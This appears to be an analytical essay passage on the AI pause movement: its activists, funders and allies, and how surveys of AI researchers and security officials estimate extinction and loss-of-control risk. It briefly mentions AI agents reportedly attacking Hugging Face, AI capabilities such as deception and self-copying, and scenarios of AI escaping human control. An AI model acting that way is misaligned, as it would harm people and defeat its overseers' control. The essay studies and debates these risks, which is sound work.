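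This supports the suspicion that the worry comes from one social world, but it doesn't show that the demand for a pause does, since many people in that world have opposed campaigning for one. Will Petillo, a PauseAI organiser, described their old reasoning on the Into AI Safety podcast, in the episode *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*. He said people around LessWrong and MIRI thought the topic was too complicated for the public, and feared that newcomers who believed they understood it would pull the effort off course. They also feared that publicity would start the race they wanted to prevent. That fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which warned of the danger, helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

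Funding suggests similar priorities. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation with roots in effective altruism, gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. The center did not call for a pause in its statement on extinction risk. PauseAI spent less than 6% of that amount over three years.

Other objections concern protest itself. One critic, answering the Effective Altruism Forum question *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, argued that PauseAI copies the climate movement without the scientific consensus that made that movement persuasive. In this view, blocking a company's doors over AI risk is like staging an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-nineteenth century. This is a fair point about persuading passers-by, but climate scientists did not have a consensus at first either, and someone who thinks disaster is five years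 away can't wait for one to form.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion relayed another objection, that campaigners who stir up public anger at AI create political power that more skilled operators may take over. AI companies might, for example, set up a consortium to regulate themselves and win it a place on the body that decides which research may go ahead. They could then block their rivals and carry on with their own work. The commenter cited as a precedent the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American regulator that was meant to restrain the railways but may have ended up helping them suppress competition.

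Another commenter replied that the companies would race less even under a captured regulator than under none. A PauseAI organiser conceded that capture was a real danger but thought a clear demand and a disciplined organisation could guard against it. The person who raised the argument still supports campaigning for a halt. The risk of capture is a better reason to draft the treaty carefully than to avoid campaigning, because a deal negotiated in private can be captured too.

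Opinion in these communities has changed. Transformer cites a survey from about 2024 of 17 prominent AI safety experts, whose main complaints about the field were that it argued too theoretically and was too insular. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at the San Francisco protest in March 2026.

### Allies from outside technology

The newer groups have tried to reach people who have never heard of LessWrong, and one unusual result is Humans First. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated it in January 2026 and that the centre gave it a loan. It was meant to have a left wing and a right wing, but in April it became a purely conservative group under Amy Kremer, an organiser of the Tea Party movement and of the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021. Kremer is not a technologist, and neither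 are two others involved in the group. Joe Allen, who helped conceive it, was a concert rigger before he wrote about technology for Steve Bannon's programme, and Spitfire News reports that the group's Florida director is vice-chair of a county Republican party.

In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists signed a Humans First letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). This isn't a call for a pause, because a company could comply while training ever stronger systems. Kremer told the Examiner that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults to kill themselves.

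Some conservatives think Humans First is a front for effective altruists. The Examiner says its early funding came from Open Philanthropy. Kremer denies taking money from Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main backer, but says the group still owes the Center for AI Safety an amount that Kremer will not disclose. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this.) The suspicion is reasonable about the group's origins, but much less so about the people at its protests. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people marching against a planned data centre through wildfire smoke and heavy rain. They included Democrats and Republicans, and most seemed to know little about Humans First beyond its name.

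Opponents of data centres may be the largest body of people acting against the AI industry. Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) calls them the loudest voices so far. A national moratorium on building data centres could slow frontier AI by limiting the computing power available for training. But Renee Spaziani, who helped to organise the Kenilworth march, suggested putting the data centre on Jeffrey Epstein's island. A protester who would accept a data centre in another state is not asking anyone to stop developing AI.

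Unions' demands vary in the same way. HIIG's *AI resistance* (2025), a German research institute's survey of opposition to AI, includes the 148-day Hollywood writers' strike, which sought limits on how studios use AI. According to AIChief, which reposted reporting by The Verge, the American teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten helped draft a document for the Future of Life Institute. She saw parallels between it and her union's "common sense guardrails" for AI in schools. Neither the limits nor the guardrails amount to a pause.

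The clearest case of outsiders backing a halt is the walkout of 20 October 2026, whose slogan was "Freeze AI Now". The organisers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement (a climate group), the consumer organisation Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race. None is a church or a parents' association. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes the aim as a freeze on "rapid" AI development together with new regulation by Congress. If freezing means halting, the organisers and those who signed the demand are pause advocates, and their alliance is much broader than the one Cowen complained about. However, National Nurses United's listing as a partner does not show how many nurses agree or whether they were consulted.

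Humans in Control, another partner, also counts as backing a pause, though less obviously. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026 to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election, according to *Announcing Humans in Control* (2026). Its long-term aim is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control, which amounts to a halt on such AI until people can control it.

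Politicians have mostly asked for less than a pause. PauseAI UK persuaded 63 British politicians to sign a letter criticising Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments, but an opponent of any pause could endorse that criticism. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026, though the meeting doesn't commit him to their demands. PauseAI says a member of the European Parliament agreed with its position but said she could not act without more public support.

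### Jobs, children and extinction

That remark sums up the case for a mass movement, but in June 2025 Waging Nonviolence (2025) doubted that one was near, because people enjoyed using chatbots and the dangers seemed too distant or abstract to make them angry. Campaigners such as Alexander McCoy, who led the left wing of Humans First until the split, reply that people are already angry about lost jobs, surveillance and what AI does to children. McCoy expects that Congress will legislate one way or another and that the organised groups that turn up will decide what goes into the law. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on extinction risk, told Transformer that advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination".

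Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argues that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints about AI will end up dropping extinction, because child-safety laws and data-centre moratoriums attract more supporters. He adds that a badly run popular campaign could ruin AI safety's two real assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. His opponents answer that extinction already ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so it has little political support to lose.

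Humans First gives Leicht's worry some support. People concerned about extinction set it up, and within half a year it was helping to stage protests whose participants just wanted to stop a data centre. PauseAI Australia is a small counterexample. Its directors accept recruits with other grievances but keep returning to extinction when they talk to politicians. The walkout has partners from other causes, but its page still quotes someone who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. The difference may come from who writes the demands, since Kremer's recruits answer to Kremer, while PauseAI's chapters must keep to a common message.

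A broad coalition can also put off the people who started it. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is a blogger's account of the London march, the first protest the blogger had ever attended. The blogger thinks everyone will die if the laboratories reach superintelligence but is otherwise keen on AI progress, dismisses worries about water use as dumb, and came away with mixed feelings. A movement that needs both this blogger and the illustrators has to say very little about whether AI is any good.

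### The quarrel over present harms

Many researchers who study harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and the mistreatment of workers, refused to join the 2023 call for a pause, even though they were natural critics of the industry. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) finds that nearly all critics of that year's letters complained that the letters neglected the harm AI was already doing. Joanna Bryson, a scholar of AI ethics, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference".

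*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes the grievances of both sides, which it warns are partly caricature. Researchers on present harms thought that talk of extinction drew money and attention away from people AI was already harming. Some had lost jobs for raising such harms, often at companies that later invested heavily in work on controlling future AI. They also saw that warnings of godlike machines made the companies' products sound powerful, which attracts staff and investment. People worried about extinction felt that their critics offered insults instead of arguments, and that focusing only on bias might be futile if a much larger disaster was coming.

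A factual disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control lay behind the insults. People who think the chance is negligible see a pause letter about superintelligence as a distraction at best, while those who think it is high struggle to see why anyone would put other problems first. The dispute got worse when people worried about control went to ethics conferences and asked researchers directly why they dismissed the danger. Such directness is normal on LessWrong, but the researchers felt interrogated.

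By February 2026, people with either concern could march together. Frieda Lurken, who founded Pull the Plug with Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, told Transformer that both sides had good points and had to come together. But the alliance has avoided the old quarrel more than settled it. Lurken came from the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Transformer names none of the 2023 critics among the day's speakers. The only academic it describes speaking, Rachael Kent, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI.

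Fournes told the marchers that people with very different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down", which is milder than PauseAI's own demand. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legally binding powers to decide how AI should develop, and such an assembly could decide against a pause.

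## What AI researchers say

Signature lists and protests reveal little about the views of most AI researchers, who have never signed or marched. AI Impacts, a research organisation with some effective altruist funding, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, describes the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something comparably bad, was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions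 of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% a little over a year later, but it only just reached 10%, with 51% of answers at or above that figure. If a few dozen people had given lower answers, the median would have been below 10%, and probably 5% again, since people tend to answer this kind of question in round numbers.

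### The extinction questions

Each respondent is randomly assigned one of three versions of the main question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives the wording. The first version asks how probable it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the second, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds a time limit to the first, "within the next 100 years".

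Everyone also gets a question about how likely high-level machine intelligence is to lead to "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" in the long run. The term means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

All three versions of the main question combine extinction with disempowerment, because AI Impacts wanted to include futures in which people survive but humanity is effectively finished. AI Impacts acknowledges that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that respondents' written comments suggest the share may be low. Reporting that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction therefore overstates what they said.

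The earlier surveys are useful mainly for comparison. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reran the 2016 survey with almost identical questions, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated it with 2,778 respondents. The medians below are answers to the first version of the main question, except in 2016, when AI Impacts asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes.

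| Survey taken | Venues | Response rate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 2 | about 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 6 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 10% | 10% |

The median answer stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, while chatbots went from a novelty to a widely used product. Researchers were therefore giving this answer well before the pause letter and the publicity that followed.

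The second version, about losing control, had a median of 10% in both 2022 and 2023, twice the median for the first. Yet losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. AI Impacts randomly assigned different people to each version, so no individual was inconsistent, and the gap probably comes from the wording. People may find a disaster more likely when the question describes a cause they can picture.

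Answers about timing depend on the wording even more than the extinction answers, which range from 5% to 10%. In the fourth survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. When asked about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they gave 2098. In the 2023 survey the gap was 69 years, according to the review of forecasting methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

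### Objections to the questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints about the 2023 AI Impacts survey from researchers invited to take it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them reflected the views of people who already expect doom. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built one day, which not every researcher believes. He also doubted that most respondents to such surveys do a careful risk analysis first.

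Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the question on "extremely bad" outcomes, which assumes that such machines will exist and leaves respondents no way to say they are impossible. None of the three versions of the main question makes that assumption, so someone who thinks the machines are impossible can answer zero. The two kinds of question produced similar medians, so the assumption can't explain much of the result.

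Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it invites speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism or making clear what the imagined AI can do and when. He is right that respondents may have had very different disasters in mind. However, the version of the question that comes closest to naming a mechanism, loss of control, got the higher answer. A more detailed scenario might well have produced higher estimates, although van Erven could reply that they would be no better founded.

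Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, agrees that the estimates are rough and differ too widely between researchers for most to be accurate. She defends asking anyway because people used to say that nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows this to be false. Her defence justifies saying that many researchers do not dismiss the risk, but it doesn't justify treating the 10% figure as a measurement.

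One experiment suggests that people's estimates of extinction risk are not firm. Ezra Karger and colleagues gave respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the same form. Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who saw the ordinary question. Grace replies that only one study has found this effect, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1% rather than 5%.

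### Who answers

Worried researchers may also have been more willing to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the subject in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, and by paying respondents $50. In the 2023 survey, extinction first came up on the third page of questions. 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the subject annoyed them.

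In 2022 Grace also tried different logos and affiliations on the invitation, including those of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and saw no systematic difference in who replied, though she says this was not a careful experiment. AI Impacts then looked up what it could about people who had not responded. In 2023 women replied at about two-thirds of the usual rate, and they expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so their absence would have lowered the median. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country between those who replied and those who didn't.

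Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Fear of extinction is unlikely to have drawn these people to the survey, yet their median estimate in 2023 was also 5%, so it is very unlikely that committed campaigners produced the result. But an estimate from someone who has given a question little thought is hardly an expert judgement. Grace points out that respondents who had thought a great deal about these effects gave similar or somewhat higher answers.

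Dietterich, who did not take the survey because he disliked the questions, illustrates the opposite bias. Based on a tiny informal poll, Grace says such people might make up 10% of those who don't respond, though she thinks this unlikely. In 2023 that would have been about 1,700 of the 20,000 people invited. If all 1,700 would have answered zero and the other nonrespondents think like the people who replied, the median for all 20,000 would fall at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. According to the FAQ, that percentile is still 5%, so the objectors alone could not have changed the median. But nobody has tested the assumption about the other 15,000 or so people who never replied.

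Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that the people who do answer are more junior, and she criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the conferences on AI ethics. Including them would have brought in more researchers who study present harms, and probably lowered the estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions that such surveys may also over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

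### What researchers name unprompted

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that surveys should not ask researchers for probabilities at all, because doing so treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Their team at University College London surveyed researchers in the summer of 2024 and included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

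The survey team invited 99,516 people, picked at random from researchers with recent AI papers on the preprint site arXiv, and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer to the open question. The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, putting some in two or three.

Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of answers, or about 126 people, named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, behind hype about AI (5.1%).

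The existential risk category is narrower than the AI Impacts question, though, because the UCL team counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, since an answer can fall into more than one category. Even with the vaguer categories of "advanced AI" and "safety" included, the total is at most 12%, so only a minority of answers raised extinction or related concerns.

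This is consistent with a median of 5% or 10%, because AI Impacts asked how probable a disaster is, while UCL counted how many people name it as their biggest worry. For example, 100 researchers might all give extinction a 5% chance, while 97 of them worry most about something they consider far more likely or can already see happening, such as fake videos before an election. If the other three worry most about extinction, the median would be 5% and the mention rate 3%.

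In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. The same respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10%.

The researchers' priorities will seem strange to someone who ranks risks by expected deaths, because a 5% chance of killing everyone is then worse than almost any amount of fake news. Perhaps researchers don't weigh risks this way, or think extinction is too distant or vague to worry about day to day. Or they may not really believe the probability they gave, as Dietterich suspects. Neither survey asked respondents to explain how their priorities fit their estimates.

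O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. I think the survey answers support the first claim better than the second. In Tech Brew's (2025) report on what is evidently the same survey, 51% of the researchers thought AI research would inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats people at most tasks, and only 24% disagreed. Many of those who named misuse or misinformation must therefore expect AGI eventually. The UCL team first published its results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

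Of the researchers, 87% also said that the benefits of AI outweigh or equal the risks. People who hold this view can still think the risks are high. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues in which about 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits.

AI Impacts and UCL have also argued about whose sample is better. The UCL paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the team analysed answers from 4.3%, which is presumably the source of the 4% that AI Impacts cites in criticising the survey. Counting the same way lowers the response rate for AI Impacts' fourth survey from 10% to 8%. (Severin Field's much smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), also had a 10% response rate.) AI Impacts did far more to test for bias. UCL reached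 a wider range of people, including social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it in other fields, which may explain some of the difference in results.

### A ranking of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems. The team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise. The study had three rounds in late 2025 and 272 participants, who rated 24 risks, looking five years ahead. It defined each risk and set a threshold for each level of harm, so van Erven's complaint about vagueness applies much less.

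If companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts expected the most severe harm from these five:

1. AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design or the ability to copy itself
2. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems
3. Weapons and cyberattacks
4. Centralisation of power
5. False information

The panel's mean estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. The estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and for five it stayed above 10% even assuming that people adopt practical safeguards.

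The study sets its threshold for a catastrophe far below extinction. More than a million deaths would count, but so would financial losses above $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The estimates are also hard to combine. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, there would be an 85% chance of at least one. The risks overlap heavily, so the panel's answers don't commit it to that figure, but experts who rate risks one at a time may not notice the combined risk their ratings imply.

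The participants were not a sample of AI researchers. They included Cameron Kerry, a lawyer and former acting US commerce secretary, and many participants are also listed as study authors. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, though the paper says the bank had no influence on the results.

False information is among the top five dangers in the Delphi study and also ranks high in the UCL and AI Impacts surveys, so worry about it doesn't depend much on how the question is asked. Other dangers that the Delphi experts rate highest are less familiar, and researchers seldom mention them unprompted. Competition is the most relevant to a pause, because slowing a race is one of pause advocates' main goals, but the study didn't cover whether anyone should slow down.

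### How fast researchers want AI to go

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys chose the global rate of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic. In December 2024, 34% chose faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% in 2023 to 9%.

About a third of these researchers want slower progress, and another third want faster progress. If 51% put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more and only 34% want slower progress, then at least 17% of all the researchers, or a third of those who gave 10% or more, see that much risk but don't want to slow down. More safety research had wider support, at 72%.

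The question is still far from one about a pause. "Much slower" is the slowest option, so someone who wants frontier development to stop has to choose the same answer as someone who would be happy with half the current pace. The question is also about what would make people optimistic, and it doesn't specify who would slow AI down or how they would enforce it. A researcher could be happiest with slow progress worldwide and still oppose every proposed treaty or law, perhaps because she expects China to ignore it. No answer fits someone who wants to prohibit only superintelligence.

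If the 9% includes nearly all the researchers who would have supported a halt, then fewer than one in ten would have supported one at the end of 2024. This is a rough estimate, but the best this survey allows. The survey was also conducted before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Amodei called for a slowdown.

A newer poll included something closer to the pause question, but it is much weaker evidence. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. Almost 40% wanted the development of the most advanced AI slowed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what appears to be the same poll and says that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development. If it is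 the same poll, more than one in ten wanted development stopped.

Cybernews polled only 103 people, so the margin of error would be about ten percentage points even if they had been chosen at random, and online polls of this kind rarely choose people that way. The poll also came less than a month after Amodei's essay, when slowing down was in the news every day. It is too weak to show that support has risen from 34% to over 50%, though its result fits with the rise in "much slower" answers before 2025. In the same poll, 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

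### Researchers inside the companies

These surveys probably cover the people building frontier AI least well. AI Impacts thinks its survey under-represents them, because their employers now publish less at the conferences it uses to find participants. Nobody seems to have surveyed a random sample of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind about extinction or a pause, so the best evidence about their views is still the list of people who signed "Pacing the Frontier".

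Industry researchers as a whole seem to view AI risk much as academics do. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or disempowerment was at least 5%, like that of other respondents, and Karanam found that about 3% of each group named existential risk as their main worry. But "industry" includes people who build recommendation systems for shops, who may have little in common with people training frontier models.

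Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed AI practitioners in 2025. They recruited through mailing lists, social media and contacts, and only 33 respondents worked in industry. Still, one result gives some reason for caution about what employees say. Among practitioners in universities and companies, 31% would let firms train models on copyrighted work without permission, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest this may reflect a conflict of interest, since easier access to data can help a practitioner's career. Slower AI development might harm a practitioner's career more than a copyright rule would.

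Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the three companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, says that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, and that they could stop on their own. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk.

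Palisade admits that its interviewees are not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and the group includes a disproportionate number of safety team members. Even so, Nanda's 10% is no higher than the median in the fourth AI Impacts survey, and most of that survey's respondents have probably never worked on safety at a frontier company. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of what she said because an AI lab pays her.

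## What foreign policy experts, security officials and military officers say

Diplomats, intelligence analysts and military officers don't usually earn more when AI improves faster, so Phuong's warning about her employer applies much less to them. Critics also say the pause campaign lacks people like them. Three retired officers and officials signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, but that is too few to show what their professions think. Two American organisations surveyed people in these fields in the spring and summer of 2026, and only one published estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

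The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that works on security risks from technology, sent 350 invitations to a survey and received 111 completed responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It offered $150 for answering more than 70 questions, which it designed to take about 30 to 50 minutes. Sixteen people answered in an interview. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

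### Who the 111 were

According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 87% of the respondents had served in the US government, half of those for ten years or more and nearly a quarter for at least 20. Of those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Department of Defense, 36% in the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President. The group includes former under secretaries and retired generals. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with the survey, says in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) that her institute had found such people very hard to reach.

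IST found participants through its professional contacts and then asked them to suggest others, so this is a convenience sample. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that it probably over-represents people who consider AI an important policy issue. A larger sample doesn't remove this kind of bias, although IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan write in the report's foreword that IST chose the sample size to make sure the group was not overly biased in either direction.

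The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and partnered with IST on the project. It also organised the pause letter and the 2025 statement, so it has an interest in showing that generals and diplomats are worried too. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and some results, such as the very low estimates of the probability of extinction, are not what a campaigner would have wanted. The funding is more likely to have influenced the choice of questions. From the start, the project aimed to measure how likely security professionals think it is that humans will lose control of AI, which is a question a pause advocate would ask.

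It is harder to tell whether these people are outsiders to technology. When IST asked about their main areas of expertise, 55% named technology or technology policy, 35% defence and 28% diplomacy. Respondents could name several areas, so a diplomat who negotiates about AI may appear under both diplomacy and technology. Of all respondents, 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% deal with the risks and opportunities of AI in their jobs.

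Many of the 55% are probably not technologists in the sense used here, since drafting export rules for chips is not building or running software. The other 45% did not name technology. Only 7% of the sample had never engaged with AI policy, so at least 38% came from other fields and had engaged with it. This group is evidence against the idea that only technologists worry about AI.

These respondents are not the outsiders Cowen was asking for, though. An arms control official who has worked on AI for three years has read many of the same reports as AI safety researchers and met some of the people who wrote them. About eight respondents (7%) lack such experience, far too few to show what a typical ambassador or colonel thinks. Comparing the respondents who named technology with those who named only defence or diplomacy would help, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues publish only the combined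 answers. IST has invited other researchers to analyse the data, so someone may still make the comparison.

### Loss of control without catastrophe

IST asked respondents how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Only 13% of respondents put the probability below 10%. Respondents' median best guess for the arrival of AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. Twenty respondents thought such systems would never become superintelligent.

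Staff at the Institute for Security and Technology have misreported the 33%, which is the median probability respondents gave for AI escaping control. The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), gives it as the share of respondents who expected this to happen. Mauro reports that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but someone who puts the probability at 33% thinks it is twice as likely not to happen.

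The wide spread suggests that respondents also had different events in mind. The press release describes the scenario as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which sounds like a takeover. But several respondents wrote about a slower process in which an organisation hands over one task after another until its staff can no longer do the work. Someone thinking of that process could answer 75% without expecting anyone to die. In a separate question, 39% ranked the gradual surrender of human agency to AI among their top three threats to national security.

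Respondents gave much lower probabilities for mass deaths. IST defined a catastrophe as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. About 26% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 40% put it at 5% or more, so the median was below 5%. A majority put the probability of extinction within 50 years below 1%. AI researchers' median of 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey is not directly comparable, because it also covers permanent disempowerment and has no time limit.

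A respondent might give 33% for loss of control and 5% for catastrophe. Even if she thinks AI could kill that many people only by escaping human control, her answers imply at most about a 15% chance of such a disaster by 2050 if control is lost within ten years. Yudkowsky and many other pause advocates think that losing control of a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Either these officials disagree, or they mean something milder by "loss of control". The published answers don't show which, but in both cases a median of 33% is poor evidence that security officials share the campaigners' fears.

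They worry more about what people will do with AI. When ranking threats, 72% put misuse by adversaries, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber weapons, in their top three, and 51% chose automated disinformation. This is unsurprising from people whose job is to watch adversaries, and AI researchers named similar concerns unprompted in the University College London survey.

IST began collecting survey answers soon after Anthropic revealed its Claude Mythos model and stopped just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili says in the press release that she is sure the incidents would have influenced the results. She is probably right, but the size of the effect is unknown.

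### How much risk is acceptable

The most quoted result is that 61% of the respondents who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk they would accept put the estimate at or above that limit. Reiner and Shanahan explain in the foreword that the idea of asking for both goes back to 1942, when the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to go ahead. IST wanted the equivalent for AI.

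Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents what probability of a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people society should accept, at most, in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1% and 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who set it at 20% or higher. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

Only 56 people, half the sample, gave concrete answers to both questions, so the 61% is 34 people. Of the 56, 25 put the danger in a higher range than their limit, nine put it in the same range, and 22 put it lower. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) compared ranges, not exact numbers, so some of the nine may think the danger is slightly below their limit. The 25 who clearly think the danger is too high are 45% of those who answered, which is not a majority. IST nevertheless opens its press release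 by saying that "a majority of national security experts" see the risk as at or above their tolerance.

The 61% also depends on how much risk people would accept. An official who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% but would accept less than 1% counts towards it, while a far more pessimistic official who puts the chance at 15% but would accept 20% does not. A third of respondents set their limit below 1%, so even a modest estimate was enough to exceed it.

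Still, 25 experienced people think the chance of AI killing millions is higher than any country should accept in order to lead in AI. They seem committed to either giving up some of that lead or reducing the danger in another way. Judging by the answers to the policy questions, most respondents prefer the second option.

### Testing before treaties

Asked to choose between the speed of AI development and safety, 38% of respondents wanted a balance, 29% leaned towards or strongly preferred speed, and 32% leaned towards or strongly preferred safety. Reiner and Shanahan describe this as "tilted toward caution", though the difference between the speed and safety groups is only about three people.

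None of the answer options mentioned a pause. Respondents who wanted frontier development to stop would presumably have said they strongly prioritised safety, but so might those who only wanted much stricter testing. Since 12% chose that option, support for a halt was probably no higher than about one in eight, even in a group already concerned with AI. The 9% of AI researchers who chose "much slower" provide a similar rough upper limit for their field.

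The respondents rated technical measures as the most effective against catastrophic risk. On a five-point scale, 74% gave testing and evaluation of models a four or a five, and 69% did so for technical safeguards. International coordination, which a worldwide pause would require, came last, with answers spread across the whole scale. Respondents may see no need for a pause if they think better testing can reduce the risk to a level they accept, and those who doubt that governments can coordinate will not expect a pause to work.

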